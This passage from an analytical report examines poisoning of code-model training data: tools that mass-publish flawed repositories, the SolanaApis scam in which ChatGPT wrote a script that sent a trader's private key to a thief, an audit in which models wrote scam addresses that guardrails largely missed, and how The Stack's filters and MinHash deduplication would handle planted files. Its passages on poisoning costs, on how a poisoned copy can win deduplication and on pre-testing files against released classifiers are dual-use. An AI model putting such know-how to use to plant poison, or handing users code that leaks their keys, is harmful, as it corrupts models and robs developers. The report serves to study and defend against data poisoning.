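The true spread could be wider, because AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect. Searching a corpus for the service's code would not reveal the full spread, because each defect the team confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 responses, so there is no common string to look for.

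Nepenthes, another tool, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from its public demonstration in 2025. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb, a released training set, that were built from two of those crawls. The two crawls held 36 of the captured pages, and the team found one of those pages in FineWeb. This is a rare direct measurement of how much of this kind of material enters a training set, and it is consistent with the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that survived when the team ran FineWeb's filters themselves.

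Code corpora such as The Stack v3 take their files from repositories, so they do not normally include web pages. In May 2026 an anonymous developer using the name the-slopinator released *Slopinator*, a tool intended to put poisoned code into repositories. Its stated aim is to "destroy the next generation of AI models" and make GitHub an unsafe source of training data. The tool takes flawed code from Poison Fountain, which has no formal connection to it, and uses a language model on the user's own computer to name and sort the files. It then publishes them as ordinary-looking repositories, each with a README and a plausible commit history. The developer acknowledges that this violates GitHub's terms of service.

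Slopinator seems to have attracted very little interest. A Hacker News post about it had 4 points and 2 comments when the page was archived. Zhang and colleagues found two mentions among 931,640 Reddit posts, though their data ends less than four weeks after the tool appeared. Neither number measures how many repositories the tool's users have published, and a successful repository would be hard to recognise.

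### Whether random bugs would harm a model

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect is unknown. They cite the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor as a reason for concern, but the comparison is weak because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response. A reversed condition in one file and a misused function in another share no trigger or pattern, so little in the training data would favor these errors over the correct versions found elsewhere.

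Random bugs are closer to untargeted poisoning, for which Xiao and colleagues had to alter 10% of a fine-tuning set. The 100,000 repositories that Apiiro detected would make up less than 0.06% of The Stack v3, and the 7,600 in FakeGit about 0.004%. Pretraining could require a smaller proportion than fine-tuning, but it would have to be more than 100 times smaller for even 100,000 repositories to be enough.

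Code corpora already contain many faults. The manual check covered only Poison Fountain's output, so there is no comparable defect rate for ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues did compare the two automatically on narrower faults. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's files referred to something that does not exist in the library, compared with 3.8% of files from The Stack. Unresolved imports were also less common in Poison Fountain's code, at 3.0% compared with 10.0%.

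Random errors might do more damage in subjects with little public code. If only a few hundred genuine files use a programming library, a few hundred flawed ones might teach a model to misuse it. Poison Fountain makes this less likely by spreading its errors over many subjects. The greater danger is that somebody could publish code with one consistent flaw in the same way, because filters that ignore program logic would probably miss that too.

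### The cost of planting

The number of repositories an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour they want to plant. At ten poisoned files per repository, the 250 documents that produced gibberish would fit in 25 repositories, and the 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack would need 50,000. FakeGit published about 300 times the smaller number of repositories, and Apiiro detected twice the larger number in the cloning campaign. The estimates of 25 and 50,000 assume that every file reaches the training corpus, so a real attacker would have to publish more.

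GitHub accounts seem to be easy for attackers to get. FakeGit averaged 1.15 repositories per account, and Hexastrike's group had 109 repositories on 103 accounts. If accounts were hard to get, the operators would presumably have put more repositories on each. Apiiro wrote that attackers can easily automate creating accounts and repositories, and that GitHub's rate limits are easy to get around. GitHub does block some sign-ups, and Slopinator's documentation mentions rejections for "suspicious network activity". Still, limiting how much code a corpus takes from each account would hardly have reduced FakeGit's share. Attackers who take over existing repositories, as in the PolinRider campaign, don't need new accounts.

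An attacker can get poisoned code for almost no money. Poison Fountain supplies it to anyone who requests it, and 98.0% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique, so removing exact copies would eliminate few of them. An attacker who wants to plant a particular flaw could not rely on random bugs and would have to produce code, then check that it contains the flaw and still looks normal. That takes more effort, but language models can do much of the writing.

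A poisoned repository also needs less upkeep than one that distributes malware. FakeGit's operators had to keep servers running to control infected machines, and had to attract visitors who would download the malware. Code that merely contains a bad coding practice needs neither servers nor visitors. Hu and colleagues' backdoor is an exception, because the attacker's server has to be running when someone later uses the agent.

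The remaining cost is replacing repositories that GitHub removes before a crawler arrives. If an attacker publishes at a steady pace, the number online at any time is:

repositories online = repositories published per week × average lifetime in weeks

An attacker who creates 100 repositories a week would have 700 online at a time if they lasted seven weeks on average, but only about four if GitHub removed each one after six hours. Fast removal would be a powerful defence, but GitHub has managed it mainly against mass forking, which is easy to recognise. People would have less reason to report repositories that contain no malware and harm no visitors, so these could well last longer than FakeGit's.

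If GitHub removes a poisoned repository after the crawl, the copy stays in the corpus unless the developer checks again. Before training, the developer could look up each repository and leave out any that are no longer on GitHub. This would also exclude legitimate projects whose owners had deleted them, but it would remove repositories that GitHub took down weeks or months after the crawl.

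## Scam code in the output of production models

FakeGit and the cloning campaign targeted people, and nobody has shown that either changed a model. In November 2024, however, ChatGPT gave a user scam code, and two blockchain security companies blamed poisoned training data.

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat log published by a cryptocurrency trader who posts as r_ocky.eth. The trader asked ChatGPT for a Python script to buy a token on the Solana blockchain. ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum, a different blockchain, and then a general script for Solana. Both were harmless. The trader then specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular trading platform on Solana. This time ChatGPT wrote code that sent the order to a service called SolanaApis, along with the private key of the trader's wallet, which gives anyone who has it control of the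 wallet.

The script contained errors, so the trader went back to ChatGPT several times to get it to run. Within 30 minutes of running it, the trader had lost about $2,500. The theft was visible in the code. As heise online's *ChatGPT* points out, a comment labelled the message the script was about to send, and the private key came right after it. *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) reports that a wallet the trader linked to the thief had collected over $100,000, so there were probably other victims.

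Pump.fun offered no official programming interface for trading. The scam's documentation filled that gap, and it described buying tokens on Pump.fun through Solana in nearly the same words as the trader's request. Genuine third-party services existed, but they take more work to use. They never ask for a private key, because the user signs each transaction on their own computer and sends only the signature.

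### The SolanaApis campaign

In 2025, the security company Netcraft described the same operation in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, which lists two host names for the fake SolanaApis interface, including the one in ChatGPT's script. According to Netcraft, developers who used the interface unknowingly sent their transactions to the attacker's wallet.

The attacker promoted SolanaApis through blog tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake accounts shared a project called Moonshot-Volume-Bot, which contained the malicious interface. The accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures, social media pages and a believable record of coding. Chen and colleagues report that documentation for SolanaApis also appeared on Medium, Stack Exchange and Postman, a site for sharing programming interfaces. In August 2025 they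 found the service still running under a slightly different domain.

Netcraft claims that the attacker built the accounts "to be indexed by AI training pipelines". As evidence, it cites the care that went into the accounts and the fact that at least five developers copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects show signs of AI coding tools such as Cursor.

Netcraft's evidence of an attempt to poison training data is weak. A thief could have made the polished profile just to reassure human visitors. The five copies show that the code spread, but the developers could have found it themselves, or their tools could have found it through a web search. Netcraft does not identify a training set that contains the code. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* repeats the claim and adds that it is unclear how well such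 efforts work.

Sharing one project from many accounts is also an inefficient way to poison a deduplicated corpus. It makes more sense as a way to reach people or to survive removals. GitHub quickly took down the repository that the trader reported.

### Training data or web search

The available evidence suggests that the theft resulted from a web search rather than poisoned training data. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web before it answered. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, called the theft a case of AI poisoning, and Chen and colleagues also present it as an example of a model absorbing malicious training data.

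The dates support this. Yu Xian found that the scam's domain was only about two months old at the time of the theft. Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time. The reports do not say which model the trader used, but a model with that cutoff could not have learned a domain registered around September 2024.

Filtering the training data would therefore probably not have prevented the trader's loss. Any model that searches the web can pick up scam links there, even if its training data is clean. Netcraft saw Perplexity, an AI search engine, recommend a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo.

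The SolanaApis repositories could still have entered later corpora, though it is uncertain whether a few dozen would be enough to affect a model. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an agent never learned a command containing an exact address from 250 short documents, and barely learned one from 2,500. The SolanaApis material might be easier to learn, because the address is a sensible answer to the request and few genuine files contain a competing one, but nobody has measured this.

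### An audit with ordinary requests

Chen and colleagues tested whether models write scam addresses without help from search. They began with two public lists of scam sites, one from the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask and one from the security company PhishFort. Together the lists had about 307,000 entries, of which 28,570 still led to a readable page.

A language model then read the visible text of each page, inferred what the site was for, and wrote short programming tasks to match. One of the resulting prompts is a request for code that checks a traveller in for an international flight through a named booking service, and another is for a script that trades on a named cryptocurrency exchange. The prompts use no jailbreak or other trick, and an honest developer could write either one.

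The team gave about 265,000 such prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. They extracted every web address from the generated code and checked it with three detection services. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

The four models wrote just over a million programs, of which about 44,000 contained a malicious address. The rate averaged 4.24% across the twelve pairings of prompt-writing and code-writing models, and ranged from 3.2% to 5.9%. Making the output of the two OpenAI models more random left their rates between 4.2% and 5.1%.

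Some of the flagged domains were on neither of the original lists. The team reported those that were still active, and MetaMask's maintainers confirmed 62 of them and added them to their list. This made the audit useful wherever the addresses came from, because MetaMask's browser plugin uses the list to block scam sites.

### Why the higher rates are not everyday rates

To test newer models, the team built a benchmark from the 3,150 prompts (1.2% of 265,114) that had led all four earlier models to write a malicious address. The team kept all 1,159 prompts that did not mention a known scam address or domain, and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Three of the researchers then read these prompts and removed 182 that did not ask for code, such as requests to summarise a page or explain how to open an account, which left 1,377.

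Seven models released in 2025 each wrote malicious addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of the benchmark prompts. The table also shows how often each model's content filter blocked the request, and the malicious rate on the 637 prompts for which all seven models wrote code.

| Model | Malicious, all 1,377 prompts | Blocked by filter | Malicious, 637 shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
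| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead came from refusing to answer. On the shared prompts, the difference between it and GPT-5 is not statistically significant.

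These percentages are a poor guide to how often a programmer would receive scam code. Every prompt in the benchmark had already caused four models to fail, which is why Chen and colleagues describe the results as stress-test rates. The 4.24% from the first audit is not an everyday rate either, because every prompt came from a scam page, and the instructions for writing it asked for a request likely to lead a model to that page. A programmer sorting a list or fixing a web form would presumably see a scam address far less often.

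The 1,377 prompts were selected because all four models, including GPT-4o, had failed on them in the first audit. When the team reran them on GPT-4o in November 2025, about two months later, it failed on 50%. The team suggests that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Part of the drop could also be chance, since this selection favours prompts on which a model happened to fail once and might not fail again.

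### Checks on the finished code

Guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content, caught little of the scam code. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails flagged 8 of about 3,400 malicious programs (0.2%) from the seven newer models, even though the team had added a category for scam interfaces to its instructions. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%.

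The low rates are not surprising, because a program that books a flight through a scam site may differ from one that books through a real airline only in the address. Without information about that address, a guardrail has little other evidence of the scam.

GPT-4o's malicious rate on the benchmark fell from 50% to 29% when it had web search and was instructed to check every address. In many of the remaining cases, the search found nothing about the site or nothing that clearly marked it as a scam.

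Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler check, looking up each address with the detection services before the user sees the code. This would catch every address the audit counted, because the audit used the same services. It would miss a domain too new to be on any list, and the one that took the trader's key was about two months old.

### Did the addresses come from training data?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. This follows only if the models learned the addresses in training, rather than finding or inventing them.

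Web search is unlikely to be the source of the scam code in the audit. The team used the models through an interface where search is optional, and turned it on only for the separate experiment with GPT-4o. The audit is therefore much better evidence about the models themselves than the trader's chat is.

It is harder to rule out that the models invented the addresses. The prompts had to include several keywords from the scam page, so many of them name the service. A model could turn that name into a plausible address by adding a common domain ending and the word "api", even if the site was not in its training data. The paper's running example may be a case of this. Its prompt asks for a script that uses the API of YoMix, a service that obscures where Bitcoins came from, and gives the service's name including its domain ending. All four models in the first audit produced addresses made of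 that name and standard parts. The output of Grok Code Fast 1 labelled the address "Assumed API base URL" and included a note to check it against the documentation.

Models do give wrong addresses. Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands and received 97 different domains. Of these, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Some of the inactive ones may once have been real sites, but models often make up an address when they haven't learned the correct one. A criminal could then register the made-up address, and an audit would record it as malicious even though no training document contained it.

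Chen and colleagues' main evidence that the malicious domains came from training data is the overlap between models. All four models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, about 60% of the average model's total, although three companies had collected their data separately. The team takes this as a sign that each company's crawler had picked up the same scams. But the models all received the same prompts with the same service names, and guessing domains from those names would produce similar overlap. The full addresses, including the part after the domain, overlapped much less. That would be expected if the models were filling in details, but partial memorization of real addresses might have the same effect.

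A control experiment, which the paper does not report, could separate the two explanations. It would test the models on scam sites that appeared after their training cutoff, or on made-up service names, and measure how often they still write an address that matches the name. If they did so about as often as for older scams, guessing would account for most of the result. The most convincing individual cases would be addresses that cannot be built from the words in the prompt. Even SolanaApis does not meet this standard, because the trader had asked for a script to buy Solana tokens, and the rest of the name is just "apis".

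The 4.24% therefore includes both memorized and guessed addresses, in unknown proportions. Both can harm the user, but cleaning the training data directly helps only with the memorized ones.

### Why output cannot identify the source or the motive

Even if a model learned an address in training, its output doesn't show which file the address came from. The scam's documentation might be on four platforms, with copies in victims' projects. The address might also come from a warning. MetaMask's list is a public GitHub repository with nearly 190,000 scam addresses, so a corpus that includes it contains many of the strings used in the audit. Tracing copies through version history can narrow the candidates, but only for someone who has the files.

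Intent is just as hard to infer from the code. A scammer could write the same documentation page to fool developers or to poison a model, and a model trained on it would behave the same way in either case. Neither the 62 new scam sites nor the other flagged addresses show that anyone was trying to influence a model.

The audit also depends on a reliable way to recognise the payload. Chen and colleagues chose malicious addresses partly because good detection services already exist for them. They write that the approach would work for other kinds of malicious code with a suitable detector. The Flask backdoor has no address to look up, so an auditor would have to judge each unsafe call in context.

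### Searching the corpus directly

A developer who has the corpus can skip the model and search the data for known bad strings. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, did this with a December 2024 archive from Common Crawl. According to Kowatek's *12,000+ API Keys and Passwords Found in Public Datasets*, the archive held 400 terabytes of compressed pages from 47.5 million hosts. The company found 219 kinds of secret, such as keys for Amazon's cloud service, and nearly 12,000 secrets still worked when the company tried to log in with them.

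The count is reliable because it includes only secrets that opened an account when tried, not strings that merely look like passwords, such as harmless examples from tutorials. However, Truffle Security's Joe Leon points out that a model cannot distinguish working keys from invalid ones during training, so both can teach it to write keys directly into code.

The scan covered a raw archive, and builders filter such archives before training on them, so some of the 12,000 secrets would never reach a model. The Stack v3, for example, replaces passwords with placeholders. The scan also measured accidental contamination, since careless owners had leaked the secrets. It does show that searching hundreds of terabytes for specific strings is feasible.

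Searching for scam addresses should produce few false alarms, because a full scam domain rarely appears in harmless files other than blocklists and warnings. Each match also comes with a file name, a repository and often a date, which an audit of the output cannot provide.

The search has limited recall because it finds only malicious domains that somebody has already listed. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the code generated for prompts with no explicit scam address contained 1,853 different malicious domains, and 1,105 of them (60%) were on neither of the two starting lists. A filter built from those lists would have missed them. It may miss fewer in real training data, since the models probably guessed some of the 1,105, and those never appeared in any corpus. A developer could also catch more by adding the other detection services and by repeating the search shortly before training,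 which would find scams reported after the crawl.

The method suits payloads that contain a known fixed string, such as a scam address or the command in Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. It is much less useful for the Flask backdoor, because searching for the unsafe call would find every file that uses it, and most of those uses would be legitimate or honest mistakes.

Tracing works backward from a suspicious output to the training data. The developer indexes the whole corpus and searches it for documents that contain a distinctive passage from the output, word for word. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's own open models. A match proves that the text was in the corpus, but not that it caused the output. If a scam address has no match, the model probably assembled it from parts, which would settle the question that Chen and colleagues' audit leaves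 open.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can do neither kind of search when the developer keeps the corpus private. Chen and colleagues list what is publicly known about the training data of their eleven models. They give a training cutoff date for seven and an approximate number of tokens for two. Outsiders cannot tell from this information whether a particular repository is in the data.

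An outsider can search Common Crawl or The Stack v3 as a substitute for a company's training corpus, but this shows only what was available to collect. The company may have its own crawler, and its filters may have removed the file or kept one that the public versions dropped. Without the corpus, an outsider also cannot count the copies of a scam page that survived deduplication, and so cannot compare a real case with the poison counts from the experiments.

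Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a repair has worked. When GPT-4o's malicious rate on the benchmark fell by half, OpenAI might have removed scam pages from its data, trained the model to be more careful, or changed nothing relevant. A company that removed a poisoned file and one that only taught its model to avoid a single address could get the same score on the next audit.

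## The Stack v2: filtering and deduplicating an open code corpus

The Stack v2, the 2024 corpus behind the StarCoder 2 models, is much easier to examine than the training data of a commercial model. BigCode, a collaboration run by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built the corpus and published identifiers for its source files. Lozhkov and colleagues describe the filters in enough detail to follow one file through them. BigCode mainly wanted to respect licences, protect privacy and train better models, so any protection against a planted Flask file is largely a side effect.

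### Sources, licences and file rules

BigCode took its code from the September 2023 version of the Software Heritage archive instead of crawling GitHub itself. It used the latest commit on each repository's main branch and kept only one of any set of repositories with identical contents. This deduplication would reduce thousands of unchanged forks, like those in the cloning campaign, to a single repository. A planted repository with new content would pass this step if the archive had copied it in time for the September 2023 version.

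The licence check was meant to exclude code whose authors restrict its reuse. The activity log listed no licence for 96.93% of repositories, so BigCode ran a detection tool on files that might contain one. BigCode excluded code under commercial licences and copyleft licences, which require derived software to carry the same terms. It kept permissively licensed and unlicensed files, so an attacker can pass this check by choosing a permissive licence or including none.

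BigCode also had fifteen volunteers review about 1,000 file extensions, and they excluded 130 that mostly held poor training data. They were judging file types, so they had no reason to look for a bad function call in one Python program.

Automatic rules then removed files that were probably data or machine output. They removed any file that had more than 100,000 lines or in which less than a quarter of the characters were letters. For most languages, they also removed files whose longest line exceeded 1,000 characters or whose average line exceeded 100. Another rule removed files containing encoded data, such as an image stored as text, if one block exceeded 1,024 characters or such blocks filled over half the file. To find generated files, BigCode used a detection tool and searched the first five lines for phrases such as "auto-generated". A short, readable Flask file passes all of these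 rules.

Lozhkov and colleagues give file counts by language for the near-deduplicated corpus and for the training set of the largest StarCoder 2 model. The difference between the two counts is the number of files the other steps removed.

| Language | Near-deduplicated corpus (million files) | Training set (million files) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 56.93 | 56.19 | 1.3% |
| Ruby | 17.79 | 17.51 | 1.6% |
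| PHP | 46.03 | 45.14 | 1.9% |
| JavaScript | 108.87 | 66.91 | 38.5% |
| Java | 154.28 | 62.27 | 59.6% |
| HTML | 90.23 | 5.23 | 94.2% |

About one Python file in 77 disappeared between the two versions. Java and JavaScript shrank much more, mostly because BigCode limited each to 200 gigabytes to keep them from dominating the corpus. If BigCode chose which files to keep at random, the limit would have reduced 250 planted Java files to about 100, but it would have removed clean Java files at the same rate, leaving the proportion of poisoned Java files unchanged.

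### How near-deduplication finds similar files

Near-deduplication removed far more, shrinking The Stack v2 from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes, a cut of 52%, according to Hugging Face. Its purpose is to remove repeated files, which waste training time and can make a model worse. *The Stack*, the paper on the corpus's first version, reports that near-deduplication significantly improved models in every experiment.

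The method measures Jaccard similarity, the fraction of two files' distinct token runs that appear in both. For example, the line "total = price * count + tax" has seven tokens, so it contains three overlapping runs of five. The first version of The Stack compared single tokens and used a similarity threshold of 0.85. BigCode later switched to runs of five and a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16–20% of files, as Chopra notes.

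Comparing every pair of files directly would take too long, because even the 784 million files left in 32 popular languages after deduplication would make about 300 quadrillion pairs. BigCode therefore used MinHash, which replaces each file with a short list of numbers called a signature.

MinHash relies on hash functions, which turn a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program applies one hash function to every run in a file and keeps only the smallest number. Across two files, the run with the smallest number is equally likely to be any of their distinct runs. The files' smallest numbers match if both contain that run and differ otherwise, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity.

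Comparing one number from each file gives only a match or no match, so the program repeats the process with 256 different hash functions. The share of the 256 numbers that match estimates the similarity. For two files with a true similarity of 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 256), or about 0.03, so the estimate for a pair right at the threshold could fall on either side of it.

Signatures make each comparison fast, but there are still too many pairs. The program therefore divides each signature into b bands of r numbers (usually called rows) and compares two files only if all the numbers in at least one band match. For files with similarity s, a given band matches with probability s^r. The chance that at least one of the b bands matches is

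P(compared) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Suppose b = 20 and r = 10. At s = 0.7, each band has a probability of 0.7^10, or about 0.028, of matching. The chance that all 20 bands fail to match is (1 − 0.028)^20, or about 56%, so the program compares the pair 44% of the time. It compares only about 2% of pairs at s = 0.5, and 99% at s = 0.85. The method finds close copies very reliably and skips most unrelated files, but its results are inconsistent near the threshold. More bands would catch more borderline pairs, but would also require more comparisons and produce more false matches.

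Finally, the program groups the matches and keeps one file per group. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C are less similar. The Stack v2 treated files as duplicates if they shared a band, without checking their estimated similarity, whereas The Stack v3 adds that check. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* also reports that a bug made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended. Near-deduplication removed 13% of The Stack v3 by size, compared with 52% of The Stack v2. Other changes probably contributed to the difference, but a planted file is now less likely to be removed because of a false match.

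### What deduplication does to poison

Deduplication reduces an attacker's 250 identical files to one, but it keeps all 250 if they are different files that make the same unsafe call, because the call is only a small part of the text in each file. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used would also survive, because they shared little beyond a short trigger phrase. Deduplication might have removed some of the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues wrote in 50 styles, if documents in the same style shared enough wording.

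A real Flask file with one call changed is much easier to detect. Suppose the file has 300 tokens and its 296 runs are all different. Replacing six adjacent tokens with six others changes ten runs, so the two versions share 286 of 306 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.93. With the bands in the example above, the program is virtually certain to compare them. In a much shorter file, the same replacement would affect a larger share of the runs, so the match would be less certain.

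Once the two versions are in the same group, the result depends on which one the program keeps. The Stack v2 preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, and settled ties by the latest commit date. If neither repository had any stars or forks, the program would usually keep a newly uploaded poisoned copy over the clean original. The Stack v3 settles ties by licence and then by the earliest repository creation date, which usually favours the original. This small change makes the rule safer without adding work, though the rule still considers stars first, and they are an imperfect sign of trust.

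Some widely used tools do not rank the copies. Chopra found that the deduplication script BigCode released for general use keeps whichever file came first in its input, and that datatrove, Hugging Face's data-processing library, also chooses arbitrarily. If the input order is random, one poisoned copy has a 50% chance of replacing the original, and with nine slightly different poisoned copies, there is a 90% chance that the one file kept is poisoned. Ranking by stars avoids this because extra copies do not improve the attacker's chances.

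Deduplication can also increase the poison rate, since programmers copy clean code as well. If a corpus has 10,000 clean Flask files and 250 independently written poisoned ones, and half the clean files are near-copies that deduplication removes, the poisoned share rises from 2.4% to 4.8%. The higher share makes no difference to an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents. It could help an attack with a common trigger, because clean examples containing the trigger weaken the effect of the poisoned ones.

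BigCode trained the StarCoder 2 models for up to five passes over the data, so a model could train on a poisoned file up to five times even if deduplication left only one copy. The experiments on poison counts do not show whether training on one poisoned file five times has as much effect as training on five different poisoned files.

### Experiments on deduplication and attack success

No one appears to have published a comparison of attack success rates for a code model trained on the same poisoned corpus with and without near-deduplication. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) comes closest. In its main experiments, the poisoned files were slightly modified copies of real ones, which a deduplicator could catch. In a further test, the researchers built poisoned files without near-duplicates and attacked a 350-million-parameter model with them.

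The attack success rate generally fell. The model also made more insecure suggestions when the trigger was absent, which would make the attack easier to notice. However, the researchers doubt that the lack of near-duplicates caused the drop. They had combined functions that do not normally occur together, and these unusual files may have been less effective poison. The result therefore applies to one way of avoiding duplicates, and a more natural set of files might not weaken the attack in the same way.

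The effect of exact duplicates is clearer in *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which tested poisoned images and text in a database that a model searches when it answers a question. Removing identical images weakened an attack that reused the same image, but had no effect on one that used a different image each time. No model was trained on the database, so the result does not show how much deduplication would weaken poison in training data.

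Filters can also look for short phrases that recur across otherwise different documents. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) tested this against poison meant to make a model reproduce copyrighted text. For the stronger attacks, a filter based on repeated three-token sequences removed over 85% of the poisoned samples and less than 20% of the clean ones. At similar rates, the filter would remove at least 212 of 250 poisoned files in a corpus of 10 million, but could also remove nearly 2 million harmless ones. Code would probably be harder to filter this way, because ordinary programs repeat many short sequences.

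### Personal data, malware and opt-outs

After deduplication, BigCode used a model called StarPII to find and redact names, usernames, email addresses, passwords, keys and IP addresses. The purpose was privacy, but redaction could also spoil a payload that contains one of these items. It would not affect the unsafe Flask call, and the address of a scam service could remain because StarPII does not look for domain names.

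BigCode then removed files that contained answers from coding benchmarks, so that the models could not score well just by remembering them. It ignored spaces and line breaks when searching, which catches copies with a different layout. A developer could use the same method to search a corpus for known scam addresses or malicious commands.

The malware scan was the only step directed at malicious code. BigCode used the antivirus program ClamAV with extra signatures (patterns that identify known malware) dated 16 November 2023, leaving out those likely to raise false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. That figure does not measure how much malware or poison the scan missed. The scan could catch copies of infected projects if somebody had identified the malware by 16 November 2023.

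Developers could also ask BigCode to leave out their code. By the deadline, 91 users and organisations had done so, and BigCode removed 1,561 repositories containing 22,066 files. An attacker would have no reason to opt out. A developer who found a poisoned copy of their project in someone else's account could withdraw their own repository, but the copy would remain.

StarCoder 2 was also trained on text that surrounds code, such as pull requests (proposals to change a project). An attacker could state a false rule there in ordinary prose, as in Hu and colleagues' more effective attack. BigCode started with about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million, requiring, among other conditions, that somebody had approved or merged each one. The approval rule uses a real review by someone who knows the project.

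The rules for issues, the public discussions of bugs and requests on GitHub, were looser. BigCode removed bots and very short messages, then kept discussions that had at least two participants or were below a length limit. No maintainer had to agree with the content. Issues supplied 11 billion of the largest model's 913 billion unique tokens, and documentation supplied another 1.6 billion. BigCode did not scan the documentation for malware, but it came from popular software libraries and a chosen list of websites, where an outsider may find it harder to publish.

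### Newer corpora and grading by language models

The Stack v3 keeps most of this pipeline, but its documentation lists no malware scan. Like The Stack v2, it judges the quality of source files by fixed rules. Other recent corpora use language models for this.

*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a common way to filter code for quality without running a large model on every file. A large model scored the quality of a sample of files from 0 to 10, and the team trained a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. The smaller model then scored all the GitHub data, and the team discarded roughly the lowest 10%. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) used separate classifiers for each programming language to keep educational and well-documented code. A planted file with clear names and helpful comments could score well under both methods.

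One of the newest openly documented code corpora, *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), goes further. The team applied fixed rules and near-deduplication to about 192 million GitHub repositories, producing a general corpus of 3.98 billion files. They then used language models to help select a smaller set for 11 programming languages.

A model labelled 50,000 files in each language by their main purpose, such as implementing an algorithm, handling web requests or testing other code. The team used these labels, along with searches for typical algorithmic code, to train small classifiers that could process the whole corpus. It also trained a classifier on quality scores from a language model. To be selected, a file had to contain enough algorithmic logic, score at least 3 out of 10 for quality, and not be generated or empty.

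The selection kept about 12% of files. The quality threshold removed few of them, since 92% of the Python files met it. Most files were rejected because they did not contain enough algorithmic code. The Flask file would probably be rejected for the same reason if it only filled in a template and returned a page, but so would a safe version of it. The filter would therefore lower the number of poisoned Flask files, but not necessarily their share of all Flask files. Tu and colleagues also recommend the larger, unselected corpus for general pretraining, so a planted file could still reach the model at that stage.

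These classifiers are unlikely to detect the unsafe call itself. The quality classifier receives only 1,024 numbers that summarise up to 8,192 tokens of code, and replacing one call in a long file probably changes those numbers very little. A large language model reading the whole file might do better, but Zhang and colleagues found that even the best of six models agreed only moderately with people about which Poison Fountain files were defective. An attacker could also test a file against the classifiers before publishing it, because Tu and colleagues have released them.

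Their near-deduplication removes fewer copies than BigCode's. Each signature has 17 bands of 15 numbers, and two Python files must match in at least three bands to count as near-duplicates. Files with a similarity of 0.85 do so only about 18% of the time, compared with 99% in the earlier example. The edited Flask file, at 0.93, would still match its original about 97% of the time. But the program keeps half of each group, ranked first by stars, instead of a single file. On its own, this rule would reduce 250 identical poisoned files to 125.

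Grading is not yet standard for source files, even in very large models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters. The company filtered its source files using only fixed rules and the removal of exact copies, then adjusted the mix of languages. Some of the rules were stricter than BigCode's. For example, Reflection AI removed third-party libraries that developers had copied into their projects, which would also remove a poisoned file hidden in one of them. It did use a quality classifier for web pages about code, where rules that depended on a low score cut the data from 958 billion to 458 billion tokens. Those pages are a likely place for false instructions in prose, but a well-written one could still score highly.

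Hugging Face warns about malicious code in The Stack v3 and adds that models trained on the corpus could generate malware. In their limitations section, Tu and colleagues discuss the choice of programming languages and the training data mixture, but not poisoning. They judged their filters by how well the resulting models solved programming problems. On one set of Python tests, a model trained on the selected files solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for a model trained on the general corpus. Such tests check whether a program gives the right answer, so a program with an unsafe call can pass them.

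## GitHub stars as a sign of trust

A corpus builder can also judge a file by the reputation of its repository, usually measured by the star count that GitHub shows on every repository page. *daVinci-LLM* required 10 stars for the code it crawled. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which presents an open language model, took pull requests, issues and commits only from repositories with more than 10 stars. For its commit data, *Seed-Coder* required at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. About 140,000 repositories qualified, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the number in The Stack v3.

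Rules like these exclude attackers who do nothing to promote their repositories. But attackers can buy stars, so the protection depends on how much stars cost and how reliably anyone can detect the bought ones.

### How StarScout detects fake stars

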